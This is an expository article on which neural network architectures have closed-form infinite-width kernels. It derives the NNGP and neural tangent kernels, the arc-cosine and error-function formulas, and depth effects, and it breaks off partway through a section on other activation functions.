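# Which neural network architectures have closed-form infinite-width kernels

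## How a very wide random network becomes a kernel

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant called a bias to each sum, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the results. The number of sums (units) in a layer is its width. Training starts from random weights and biases, so an untrained network is a random function of its input. The distribution of this function is complicated for a narrow network but gets simpler as the hidden layers, those between input and output, get wider. In the *infinite-width limit*, where the number of units in each hidden layer goes to infinity, a single function of two inputs often describes the network's behaviour completely. This function is called a kernel, and it scores how similar the two inputs are.

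Some architectures have a kernel with an explicit formula. Others have a kernel that must be computed numerically, and some have no fixed kernel. Which case applies depends on design choices such as the activation function, pooling, normalisation and attention.

Radford Neal found the first case in 1994, for networks with one hidden layer. He was working on Bayesian inference and wanted to know what a probability distribution over weights implies about the functions a network computes. *Computing with Infinite Networks* (Williams, 1997) derived the first explicit kernels. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to deep networks at about the same time. All of this work concerned random networks or Bayesian inference. *Neural Tangent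 Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) added a second kernel, which describes training by gradient descent.

### One hidden layer

Take a network with $d$ inputs, $n$ hidden units and one output:

$$h_j(x) = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\omega_{jk}x_k + \sigma_b\beta_j, \qquad f(x) = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,\phi(h_j(x)) + \sigma_b c.$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function, the parameters $\omega_{jk}, \beta_j, v_j, c$ are independent standard Gaussian variables, and $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$ set the overall size of the weights and biases. The *preactivation* $h_j(x)$ is the weighted sum that unit $j$ receives before its activation function acts. The factor $1/\sqrt n$ keeps the variance of the sum over units from growing with the width $n$, because a sum of $n$ independent terms of similar size has a variance proportional to $n$.

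For any finite set of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, the output vector $(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_m))$ is, apart from the bias, a scaled sum over hidden units of the vectors $v_j\,(\phi(h_j(x_1)),\dots,\phi(h_j(x_m)))$. Each unit's weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, so these $n$ vectors are independent and identically distributed. They have mean zero because $v_j$ does. By the multivariate central limit theorem, their scaled sum becomes jointly Gaussian as $n\to\infty$, provided each term has finite variance. Neal (2022) points out in the slides *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* that the variance is finite for bounded activation functions such as tanh, and for other common ones when the weights into the hidden layer are Gaussian.

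A Gaussian process is a random function whose values on every finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The one here has mean zero, so the covariances between its values at pairs of inputs determine it completely.

The law of large numbers explains why those covariances are not themselves random. Suppose someone freezes the hidden layer and redraws only the output weights and bias. The output is then a weighted sum of Gaussians, hence exactly Gaussian at any width, with covariance

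$$\hat K(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi(h_j(x))\,\phi(h_j(x')) + \sigma_b^2.$$

With ten hidden units, this number depends heavily on the random hidden weights. But it contains an average over $n$ independent units, which converges to its expected value as $n$ grows. The limit is the *NNGP kernel* (for neural network Gaussian process), which is the covariance between an infinitely wide random network's outputs at two inputs.

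Williams expected the distance from the Gaussian process to shrink like $n^{-1/2}$ as the width $n$ grows. In experiments with a single input and sigmoidal units, a finite network needed on the order of hundreds of hidden units to match the limit's predictions, though sometimes ten sufficed.

### More layers, one pair of inputs at a time

In the limit, the preactivations of different units in the next layer are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance between them, which makes them independent. The layer above therefore sums independent terms again, and the same argument applies. Write $K$ for the covariance of the preactivations in one layer and $K_{\text{new}}$ for the covariance one layer up. For dense layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit below,

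$$K_{\text{new}}(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)] + \sigma_b^2, \qquad (u,v)\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}K(x,x)&K(x,x')\\K(x,x')&K(x',x')\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

The recursion starts from the first preactivations, for which $K(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\,x\cdot x'/d + \sigma_b^2$.

The variables $u$ and $v$ are the preactivations of one typical unit on the two inputs. The expectation $\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]$ measures how similar the inputs are after the activation function, averaged over all the units of an infinitely wide layer. As a function of the two variances and the correlation, it is called the *dual activation* of $\phi$. The factor $\sigma_w^2$ rescales it. Both inputs share the same biases, so the term $\sigma_b^2$ adds the same covariance to every pair and makes different inputs more similar.

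For each pair of inputs, the two-dimensional integral depends on the previous layer only through $K(x,x)$, $K(x,x')$ and $K(x',x')$. The activation function affects the kernel only through this integral. The Gaussian process is a distribution over whole functions, but computing the kernel doesn't require treating it as one. Jacot and colleagues remark that their proofs don't need the process to exist, because they only use a two-dimensional Gaussian vector. For a dataset of $m$ inputs, we can compute the kernel one pair at a time, carrying a $2\times2$ covariance matrix up through the layers.

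The argument so far has a gap. At finite width, the preactivations of the second hidden layer are not quite Gaussian, and its units are not quite independent because they all take their inputs from the same first layer. Lee, Bahri and colleagues avoided this problem in their main derivation by sending the widths to infinity one layer after another. But in a real network all the layers are finite at once, and the speed at which one layer approaches its limit could in principle affect the layers above it. Matthews and colleagues proved convergence when all the widths grow together, even at very different rates, for every continuous activation function that satisfies $|\phi(u)|\le c+m|u|$ for some constants $c$ and $m$. This bound prevents the activation function from producing heavy tails. Without it, $\phi$ could turn a Gaussian variable into a Cauchy variable, which has no mean or variance.

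They also measured the convergence by passing 10 random inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks (ReLU is the activation function $\max(0,u)$) and comparing the outputs with 2,000 draws from the Gaussian process. The discrepancy shrank with width at every depth they tried, and at equal width it was larger for deeper networks.

### The kernel of gradient descent

The NNGP kernel describes a network at initialisation. To describe training, suppose gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and very small steps minimises the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i (y_i - f(x_i))^2$ on training inputs $x_i$ with targets $y_i$. By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$ then moves according to

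$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = \eta\sum_i \hat\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\bigl(y_i - f_t(x_i)\bigr), \qquad \hat\Theta_t(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f_t(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_t(x'),$$

where $\theta$ collects all the parameters. Each training example pulls the prediction at $x$ in proportion to its current error and to $\hat\Theta_t(x,x_i)$. This is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK): the inner product, between two inputs, of the output's gradients with respect to all parameters.

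At finite width the NTK is random and changes during training. For one hidden layer with a scalar input, no biases and $\sigma_w=1$, Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in their survey *Neural Tangent Kernel*, write it out as

$$\hat\Theta(x,x') = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\Bigl(\phi(\omega_jx)\phi(\omega_jx') + v_j^2\,\phi'(\omega_jx)\phi'(\omega_jx')\,xx'\Bigr).$$

This is again an average over units, and at initialisation the law of large numbers sends it to its expectation. For a deeper dense network the limit obeys a recursion that runs alongside the one for $K$:

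$$\Theta_{\text{new}}(x,x') = K_{\text{new}}(x,x') + \Theta_{\text{old}}(x,x')\cdot\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)],$$

with the same $(u,v)$ as before and with $\Theta=K$ at the first layer. The term $K_{\text{new}}$ comes from the new layer's own parameters. The gradient with respect to a weight is just the activation that the weight multiplies, so the inner product of these gradients reproduces the covariance formula. The other term comes from all the parameters further down. Their gradients reach the output through the new layer, and on the way each picks up a weight and a slope $\phi'$. Averaging over units turns the squared weights into $\sigma_w^2$ and the slopes into $\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]$. The NTK thus needs one more integral than the NNGP kernel, over the same $2\times2$ covariance.

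The kernels are easy to check for a linear network, with $\phi(u)=u$, $\sigma_w=1$ and $\sigma_b=0$. Then $K$ equals $x\cdot x'/d$ at every layer and $\phi'$ is always 1, so each layer adds one more copy of $K$ to the NTK. After $L$ layers of weights, $\Theta = L\,x\cdot x'/d$.

The NTK stays nearly constant during training because of the $1/\sqrt n$ in front of the sum. This factor makes the gradient with respect to any single weight small, so each weight moves by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, which changes the output by order $1/n$. The one-hidden-layer network has of order $n$ such weights, so together they change the output by a finite amount. The kernel hardly changes because it is an average over units that have each barely moved. Jacot and colleagues proved that it is constant in the limit for smooth activation functions, taking the widths to infinity in sequence. In *Wide Neural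 Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed that for hidden layers of equal width $n$ and learning rates below a threshold, the kernel changes by at most order $n^{-1/2}$ over the whole of training. When they trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for $2^{17}$ steps, the change shrank faster than that as width grew, closer to $1/n$. All this assumes a particular scaling of weights and learning rates with width, and under other scalings the kernel keeps changing.

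### Predicting with a kernel

Both kernels plug into the same formula. Let $X$ be the $m$ training inputs, $y$ the vector of their targets, $k(X,X)$ the $m\times m$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $k(x,X)$ the row of values between a new input $x$ and the training inputs. The predicted mean is

$$\bar f(x) = k(x,X)\,\bigl[k(X,X)+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 I\bigr]^{-1}y.$$

With $k=K$, this is the exact Bayesian prediction of an infinitely wide network when the prior is the random initialisation and the targets have Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. With $k=\Theta$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon=0$, it is the average prediction, over random initialisations, of an infinitely wide network trained to convergence by gradient descent on squared error. Both predictions can be computed without building or training a network.

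The two predictions generally differ. If gradient descent trains only the output layer, the tangent kernel is the NNGP kernel, and the trained networks are draws from the Bayesian posterior. Lee, Xiao and colleagues find that if it trains every layer, the distribution of trained networks does not match any Bayesian posterior, except possibly when the two kernels are proportional, as in the linear example above. They trained 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, and the mean and variance of the outputs followed the NTK prediction closely throughout training. The Bayesian prediction was similar but visibly different.

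Matthews and colleagues compared the NNGP with careful posterior sampling from finite Bayesian networks that had three hidden layers of 50 units each. The two agreed closely on five of six small datasets, but not on the sixth, a yacht-design problem with the most input dimensions, where the finite network predicted better. On one dataset of 100 points, the sampling took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the kernel took seconds.

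### Three questions for any architecture

The infinite-width limit involves three separate questions. For dense networks with well-behaved activation functions, the answer to all three is yes, so they can look like a single result. For other architectures, the answer can be yes to one question and no to another.

1. Does the limit exist? That is, do the outputs on every finite set of inputs settle into some distribution as the width grows?
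2. Does one deterministic kernel describe the limit, and does that kernel stay fixed during training?
3. Does the kernel have a closed form?

An infinite-width limit can exist without a kernel to describe it. Neal gives an example in which the output weights follow a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance, and are scaled by $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The random function converges, but not to a Gaussian process. Individual hidden units keep a noticeable effect however many there are, and Neal knows of no feasible way to do inference with the limit directly. A further requirement is that the kernel stay fixed during training. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) gives the standard objection that a fixed kernel cannot capture feature learning, the reorganisation of a network's internal representations as it trains.

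A kernel can also exist without a formula. Neal's original argument, which Williams described as an existence proof, showed that the limit is a Gaussian process but did not give the covariance function needed to use it. Williams derived that function for two kinds of hidden unit by solving the integral.

*Closed form* here means a finite formula in elementary functions and the error function (the scaled integral of the Gaussian bell curve), evaluated from the covariances of the layer below. The definition applies to each layer separately, so a ten-layer kernel counts if every layer has such a formula, even if the full expression is very long. Some activation functions lead to formulas with other special functions, and these form a separate category.

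A kernel can be computed efficiently without a closed form. For activation functions without a known formula, Lee, Bahri and colleagues rescaled all inputs to the same length, so that the dual activation depends on just one variance and one correlation. They tabulated it once on a grid and interpolated from the table for every pair of inputs and every layer. Filling in the kernel matrix this way typically took less time than solving the linear equations for the prediction. Solving them takes time proportional to $m^3$ for $m$ training examples, whether or not the kernel has a formula. Golikov and colleagues consider the direct approach feasible for about ten thousand training examples, but not for a hundred thousand without major optimisations.

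When a network's kernel can't be derived analytically, the *Neural Tangents* library (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) estimates it by drawing many finite random networks and averaging their kernels. The estimate has sampling noise and, for some architectures, a bias that disappears only as the width grows. *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning* (2026) approximates NNGP and NTK kernels with random networks of width 1,000, and identifies the lack of closed-form expressions as the main bottleneck in applying its algorithm to them.

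## Fully connected networks with ReLU or error-function activations

A fully connected network has closed-form kernels when the two averages in the recursions, $\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]$ and $\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]$, have closed forms. The standard examples are ReLU and the error function, $\operatorname{erf}(u)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^u e^{-s^2}ds$. In both cases the result depends on the angle of a wedge in the plane.

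### The ReLU integral

Let $q=K(x,x)$ and $q'=K(x',x')$ be the variances of $u$ and $v$, and write their correlation as $c=\cos\theta$, with $\theta$ between $0$ and $\pi$. We can build $u$ and $v$ from two independent standard Gaussians $z_1$ and $z_2$:

$$u=\sqrt q\,z_1,\qquad v=\sqrt{q'}\,(z_1\cos\theta+z_2\sin\theta).$$

The bracket has variance $\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta=1$ and covariance $\cos\theta$ with $z_1$, as required. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so both square roots come out of the expectation:

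$$\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]=\sqrt{qq'}\;\mathbb E\bigl[\phi(z_1)\,\phi(z_1\cos\theta+z_2\sin\theta)\bigr].$$

Now switch to polar coordinates, $z_1=r\cos\alpha$ and $z_2=r\sin\alpha$. The second argument becomes $r\cos(\alpha-\theta)$. The product is nonzero only where $\cos\alpha$ and $\cos(\alpha-\theta)$ are both positive, which means $\theta-\frac\pi2<\alpha<\frac\pi2$. This is a wedge with its tip at the origin and an opening angle of $\pi-\theta$. Inside it both ReLUs act as the identity, so the expectation on the right is

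$$\frac1{2\pi}\int_0^\infty r^3e^{-r^2/2}\,dr\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\alpha\,\cos(\alpha-\theta)\,d\alpha.$$

Two of the three powers of $r$ come from the activations and one from the area element. The radial integral equals 2. For the angular one, use $\cos\alpha\cos(\alpha-\theta)=\frac12[\cos\theta+\cos(2\alpha-\theta)]$. The constant term contributes $\frac12(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta$ and the other contributes $\frac12\sin\theta$. Hence

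$$\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]=\frac{\sqrt{qq'}}{2\pi}\bigl[\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\bigr].$$

The slope of a ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so $\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]$ is the probability that the point $(z_1,z_2)$ lands in the wedge, which is $(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$.

With $\sigma_w^2=2$ the factors of 2 cancel, and two functions of the correlation contain everything:

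$$\kappa_1(c)=\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\,(\pi-\arccos c)}{\pi},\qquad \kappa_0(c)=1-\frac{\arccos c}{\pi}.$$

*Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (Cho and Saul, 2009) derived these as the first two members of a family called arc-cosine kernels, one for each activation function $\max(0,u)^n$ with $n=0,1,2,\dots$ ($n=0$ is the step function). It used a slightly different derivation, which stretches the wedge into a quadrant, solves the case $n=0$ by contour integration, and differentiates that result to obtain the higher powers. For $n=2$ the bracket becomes $3\sin\theta\cos\theta+(\pi-\theta)(1+2\cos^2\theta)$.

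The radial and angular integrals separate because the tip of the wedge is at the origin. A nonzero activation threshold moves the tip away from the origin. *Sparsity-depth Tradeoff in Infinitely Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2023) covers networks where a threshold sets the fraction of active units, and its kernel formula contains an integral over an angle. At threshold zero, where half the units are active, this integral reduces to the arc-cosine formula.

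### The error function

Williams obtained the other classic formula:

$$\mathbb E[\operatorname{erf}(u)\operatorname{erf}(v)]=\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{2K(x,x')}{\sqrt{(1+2K(x,x))(1+2K(x',x'))}}.$$

Williams derived the error-function kernel by multiplying the argument of one error function by a dummy parameter, differentiating with respect to that parameter, integrating by parts and recognising the result as the derivative of an arcsine. The same kernel can be derived probabilistically, using the wedge from the ReLU case.

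The error function is a scaled and shifted Gaussian cumulative distribution function, so $\operatorname{erf}(u)$ is the average of $\operatorname{sign}(\sqrt2\,u+g)$ over a standard Gaussian $g$. Likewise, $\operatorname{erf}(v)$ is the average of $\operatorname{sign}(\sqrt2\,v+g')$ over an independent standard Gaussian $g'$. The expectation of $\operatorname{erf}(u)\operatorname{erf}(v)$ is therefore the average of $\operatorname{sign}(a)\operatorname{sign}(b)$, where $a=\sqrt2\,u+g$ and $b=\sqrt2\,v+g'$. These two variables are jointly Gaussian with variances $1+2K(x,x)$ and $1+2K(x',x')$ and covariance $2K(x,x')$, so their correlation $\rho$ is the fraction inside Williams's arcsine. By the wedge argument, $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, so the average of the product of their signs is $1-\frac2\pi\arccos\rho=\frac2\pi\arcsin\rho$.

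The same derivation does not work for tanh. Tanh is also a rescaled cumulative distribution function, but of the logistic distribution, so averaging over the noise would turn $u$ into the sum of a Gaussian and a logistic variable. That sum is not Gaussian, so the wedge argument no longer applies. In practice this matters little, since Williams notes that a suitably scaled error function looks very similar to tanh.

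For the NTK we also need the derivative, $\phi'(u)=\frac2{\sqrt\pi}e^{-u^2}$. The product $\phi'(u)\phi'(v)$ is a Gaussian function, so its expectation is a Gaussian integral, which Lee, Xiao and colleagues give as $\frac4\pi\det(I+2\Sigma)^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the $2\times2$ covariance matrix of $u$ and $v$.

### What homogeneity adds

Both activation functions satisfy the definition of a closed form, but the ReLU kernel has a simpler structure. A function with $\phi(au)=a\,\phi(u)$ for every $a>0$ is *positively homogeneous*, and this property let us pull $\sqrt q$ and $\sqrt{q'}$ out of the integral. Without biases and with $\sigma_w^2=2$, one layer acts as

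$$K_{\text{new}}(x,x')=\sqrt{K(x,x)\,K(x',x')}\;\kappa_1(c).$$

Since $\kappa_1(1)=1$, the variances $K(x,x)$ stay the same from layer to layer, and only the correlation changes, from $c$ to $\kappa_1(c)$. The NNGP kernel of a network with $\ell$ hidden layers is therefore, up to a constant, the product of the two input lengths and the value obtained by applying $\kappa_1$ to the input correlation $\ell$ times. *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (Han, Zandieh and colleagues, 2022) gives the corresponding factorisation for activation functions that scale as any power of their input, such as leaky ReLU and rectified polynomials.

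The error function lacks this property, so its kernel depends on the scale of the inputs as well as the angle $\theta$ between them. For two inputs with correlation 0.5 and one hidden layer without biases, ReLU gives a correlation of 0.609 at any preactivation variance, while erf gives 0.466 at variance 1 and 0.354 at variance 100. For very large inputs, the error function behaves like a sign function, and the correlation tends to $1-2\theta/\pi$, which is one third in this example.

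The weight variance matters less for ReLU. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) uses $\sigma_w^2=1$, so the NNGP kernel halves with every hidden layer. The correlations are the same as for $\sigma_w^2=2$, so the choice affects only the kernel's scale. Adding a bias variance $\sigma_b^2$ at each layer does change the correlations. The kernel still has a closed form, but the input lengths no longer factor out.

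Cho and Saul found the benefit of homogeneity experimentally. They composed arc-cosine kernels of different degrees, and the compositions worked well only when every layer above the first used the ReLU kernel, $n=1$. They had no formal explanation but suspected that the other degrees lose or distort information about the input's length, since the step function ($n=0$) discards the length and $n=2$ squares it.

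Because of homogeneity, along any ray from the origin, the output of a network without biases is proportional to the distance from the origin, so the network cannot fit arbitrary targets at two inputs that point in the same direction. The kernel matrix is singular if the training set contains two such inputs. If no two training inputs point in the same direction and the network has at least two hidden layers, the NTK matrix is invertible. For datasets with inputs that point in the same direction, St-Arnaud and colleagues propose first mapping the inputs onto a sphere with one extra dimension.

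### Two hidden layers by hand

As an example, suppose a ReLU network with no biases and $\sigma_w^2=2$ receives two inputs $60^\circ$ apart, so $c=0.5$. Both inputs have squared length $d/2$, so the first preactivations have variance 1. (Many papers get the same numbers from unit-length inputs and an unscaled first layer.) Before the first activation function is applied, the NNGP kernel and the NTK both equal 0.5.

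For the first hidden layer,

$$\kappa_1(0.5)=\frac{0.866+0.5\times2.094}{\pi}=0.609,\qquad \kappa_0(0.5)=1-\frac{60^\circ}{180^\circ}=0.667.$$

With $\kappa_0$ as the slope factor, the NTK recursion gives $0.609+0.5\times0.667=0.942$.

The second hidden layer starts from correlation 0.609, an angle of $52.5^\circ$:

$$\kappa_1(0.609)=\frac{0.793+0.609\times2.226}{\pi}=0.684,\qquad \kappa_0(0.609)=1-\frac{52.5^\circ}{180^\circ}=0.708.$$

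The NTK is now $0.684+0.942\times0.708=1.351$.

To interpret the NTK, we have to compare it with its value for two identical inputs. In that case $\kappa_1=\kappa_0=1$ and each layer adds 1, so the value is 2 after one hidden layer and 3 after two. The table extends the calculation to ten layers and includes the infinite-depth limit.

| Hidden layers | NNGP kernel | Last slope factor $\kappa_0$ | NTK | NTK ÷ value for identical inputs |
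|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.667 | 0.942 | 0.471 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 0.708 | 1.351 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.898 | 0.847 | 4.108 | 0.373 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | ∞ | 0.250 |

The two kernels' predictions at the second input can differ when the only training example is the first input with target 1. With two hidden layers, the noise-free Bayesian prediction is 0.684, while gradient descent on all the layers predicts 0.450 on average.

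### Correlations in deep networks

In the table the NNGP correlation climbs towards 1. This happens for every pair of inputs, because $\kappa_1(c)>c$ whenever $c<1$. To see how fast, we can use an expansion from Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*:

$$\kappa_1(1-t)\approx1-t+\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}\,t^{3/2},\qquad \kappa_0(1-t)\approx1-\frac{\sqrt2}{\pi}\,t^{1/2}.$$

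Each layer reduces a small angle $\theta$ to roughly $\theta-\theta^2/(3\pi)$. The reduction gets smaller as the angle does, so the angle shrinks slowly, to about $3\pi/\ell$ after $\ell$ layers. In the limit of infinite depth, the NNGP kernel has the same value for every pair of inputs with equal norm, so the kernel matrix of a dataset of such inputs has identical entries and is singular.

The NTK degenerates differently. As depth grows, the ratio of its value for different inputs to its value for identical inputs tends to one quarter, whatever the original angle was. At large depth the slope factor is $\kappa_0\approx1-\theta/\pi\approx1-3/\ell$, so the recursion becomes $\Theta_{\text{new}}\approx1+(1-3/\ell)\,\Theta$. Substituting $\Theta=a\ell$ gives $a=1-3a$, so $a=\frac14$. The NTK therefore grows by about $\frac14$ per layer for different inputs, compared with 1 per layer for identical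 inputs.

A matrix with 1 on the diagonal and $\frac14$ everywhere else is invertible, so the limiting predictor can still fit its training data. But with this matrix, the prediction formula gives the same value, $\sum_i y_i/(m+3)$, at every input outside the training set, where $m$ is the number of training examples. With 100 examples, that value is 97% of the mean target.

St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that this collapse comes from taking depth to infinity while holding the dataset fixed, and from training for infinite time. They prove that a very deep ReLU kernel keeps a well-behaved, non-trivial output if depth and stopping time grow suitably with the number of training examples. The result holds for arbitrary data on a sphere but assumes width grows much faster than depth.

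That assumption matters because finite networks degenerate faster than the kernel predicts. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) finds that in a random ReLU network of fixed width, the angle between two inputs shrinks exponentially with depth rather than like $1/\ell$. The infinite-width calculation also treats this angle as deterministic, although it is random in a finite network. The closed-form kernel therefore approximates a network poorly unless its depth is small compared with its width.

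At ordinary depths, adding layers has surprisingly little effect. On a sphere, a kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs splits functions into components of increasing frequency $k$, much as a Fourier series does. Each frequency has an eigenvalue, and kernel regression learns components with large eigenvalues most easily. Bietti and Bach proved that the rate at which the eigenvalues decay depends only on how the kernel behaves near $c=1$ and $c=-1$, specifically on the lowest non-integer power of $t$ in expansions like the ones above. Composing $\kappa_1$ with itself preserves the power $\frac32$, and the NTK keeps the power $\frac12$ from $\kappa_0$. For $d$-dimensional inputs and any depth of at least two hidden layers, the eigenvalues decay like $k^{-d-2}$ for the NNGP kernel and $k^{-d}$ for the NTK.

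Networks with one hidden layer are a partial exception. Since $\max(0,u)=\frac12u+\frac12|u|$, such a network without biases is the sum of a linear function and an even function, so its kernel cannot learn nonlinear odd functions. Adding biases or a second hidden layer removes this restriction. Adding more layers after that changes only the constants in front of the decay.

Their experiments agree with the theorem. Trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, the NNGP kernel reached test accuracies of 98.60% to 98.67% for one to four hidden layers, and the NTK reached 98.46% to 98.53%. The Laplace kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|}$, which has the same eigenvalue decay as the NTK but is not derived from a network, reached 98.39%.

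Cho and Saul had found more benefit from depth. They used support vector machines, a kind of kernel classifier, on two sets of images that other researchers had constructed to favour deep architectures, and kernels composed up to six times often beat the single-layer versions. In recognising convex shapes, different arc-cosine kernels had error rates from 17.15% to 20.51%, compared with 19.13% for a Gaussian kernel. The two results are compatible because an asymptotic decay rate does not determine the constants, which can matter on a particular dataset. But such a benefit is much weaker than the advantage usually claimed for deep networks, and Bietti and Bach conclude that fixed kernels are the wrong tool for explaining that advantage in fully connected networks.

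### The effect of the kink

The non-integer powers come from the kink of the ReLU at zero. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2026) made this precise for activation functions that are smooth except possibly at zero. Let $s$ be the order of the first derivative that jumps there. ReLU has $s=1$ because its slope jumps. CELU, which replaces the flat half of ReLU with an exponential curve that joins the line at the same slope, has $s=2$. For finite $s\ge1$, the dual activation contains a term proportional to $t^{s+1/2}$ near $c=1$. In networks with biases, the eigenvalues then decay like $k^{-(d+2s)}$ for the NNGP kernel and $k^{-(d+2s-2)}$ for the NTK, again at every depth.

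So the decay rate depends only on the order of the kink. Leaky ReLU and SELU (another variant with an exponential negative part) also have slopes that jump at zero, and their kernels can represent the same functions as ReLU's. Making the activation one degree smoother speeds up the decay by two powers of $k$ and restricts the kernel to smoother functions.

Unlike ReLU, the error function is smooth. For smooth activation functions other than polynomials, the eigenvalues decay faster than any power of $k$, although with biases the kernel can still approximate any continuous function on the sphere. The difference is visible in the closed forms. In the ReLU formula, $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ and $\arccos c$ both have infinite slope at $c=1$. An arcsine also has infinite slope when its argument is 1, but in Williams's formula the argument for two identical inputs is $2q/(1+2q)$, which is always less than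 1.

The kink affects how the ReLU NTK separates nearby inputs. A kernel corresponds to a map from inputs to feature vectors, and for $\kappa_0$ the squared distance between the feature vectors of two unit-length inputs is $2-2\kappa_0(c)=2\theta/\pi$. The distance is therefore proportional to $\sqrt\theta$, which is much larger than $\theta$ when the angle is small. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, showed that as a result the NTK of a ReLU network with one hidden layer admits functions of unit norm that change arbitrarily steeply, while the NNGP kernel, which contains only $\kappa_1$, does not. They describe a trade-off in which the NTK can approximate rougher functions but gives weaker guarantees that a small change in the input has a small effect on the output.

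## Other activation functions and gated units

About a dozen other activation functions have explicit dual activations. Han and colleagues compiled them, added several of their own, and supplied many of the NTK terms that earlier papers had left out. All the formulas come from four ways of evaluating the same two-dimensional integral.

ELU and GELU are variants of ReLU. ELU equals $u$ for positive inputs and $e^u-1$ for negative ones. GELU, common in language models, is $u\,\Phi(u)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Tsuchida, Pearce and colleagues derived the kernels of both in *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (2020). Daniely and colleagues covered Hermite polynomials in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (2016). Han and colleagues credit the sine and cosine kernels to Rahimi and Recht, who used these functions to obtain the Gaussian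 kernel, and to Louart and colleagues.

The table uses $q$, $q'$ and $c=\cos\theta$ as before for the variances and correlation of $u$ and $v$, and $r=c\sqrt{qq'}$ for their covariance.

| Method | Activation $\phi(u)$ | $\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]$ | Derived by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar wedge | $\max(0,u)^n$ | $(qq')^{n/2}J_n(\theta)/(2\pi)$, with $J_0=\pi-\theta$ and $J_1=\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta$ | Cho and Saul |
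| Polar wedge | leaky ReLU, $\max(u,\alpha u)$ | $\alpha r+(1-\alpha)^2\times$ the ReLU formula | later extensions of Cho and Saul |
| Polar wedge, after adding noise | $\operatorname{erf}(u)$ | the arcsine formula of the previous section | Williams |
| Completing the square | $e^{Au}$ | $e^{A^2(q+q'+2r)/2}$ | work before Daniely and colleagues |
| Completing the square | $e^{-Au^2}$ | $\bigl[(1+2Aq)(1+2Aq')-4A^2r^2\bigr]^{-1/2}$ | Williams |
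| Completing the square | GELU | elementary, written out below | Tsuchida and colleagues |
| Completing the square and wedge | ELU, SELU | **needs the bivariate normal distribution function** | Tsuchida and colleagues |
| Fourier identity | $\sin u$ | $e^{-(q+q')/2}\sinh r$ | Rahimi and Recht; Louart and colleagues |
| Fourier identity | $\cos u$ | $e^{-(q+q')/2}\cosh r$ | Rahimi and Recht; Louart and colleagues |
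| Fourier identity | $\sqrt2\sin(\sqrt{2A}\,u+\frac\pi4)$ | $e^{-A(q+q'-2r)}$ | Rahimi and Recht |
| Hermite orthogonality | $u^2$ | $qq'+2r^2$ | Han and colleagues, for all polynomials |
| Hermite orthogonality | $u^3$ | $9qq'r+6r^3$ | Han and colleagues, for all polynomials |

### Four ways to do the integral

Leaky ReLU requires no integral beyond the polar wedge integral used for ReLU, because it equals $\alpha u+(1-\alpha)\max(0,u)$. Expanding the product of two leaky ReLUs and taking expectations gives a multiple of the ReLU formula plus terms that contain $\mathbb E[uv]=r$ and $\mathbb E[u\max(0,v)]=r/2$.

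When the activation is an exponential of a linear or quadratic function, the kernel's Gaussian integral can be computed by completing the square. Multiplying the activation by the Gaussian density gives another Gaussian function, whose integral has a closed form involving a determinant.

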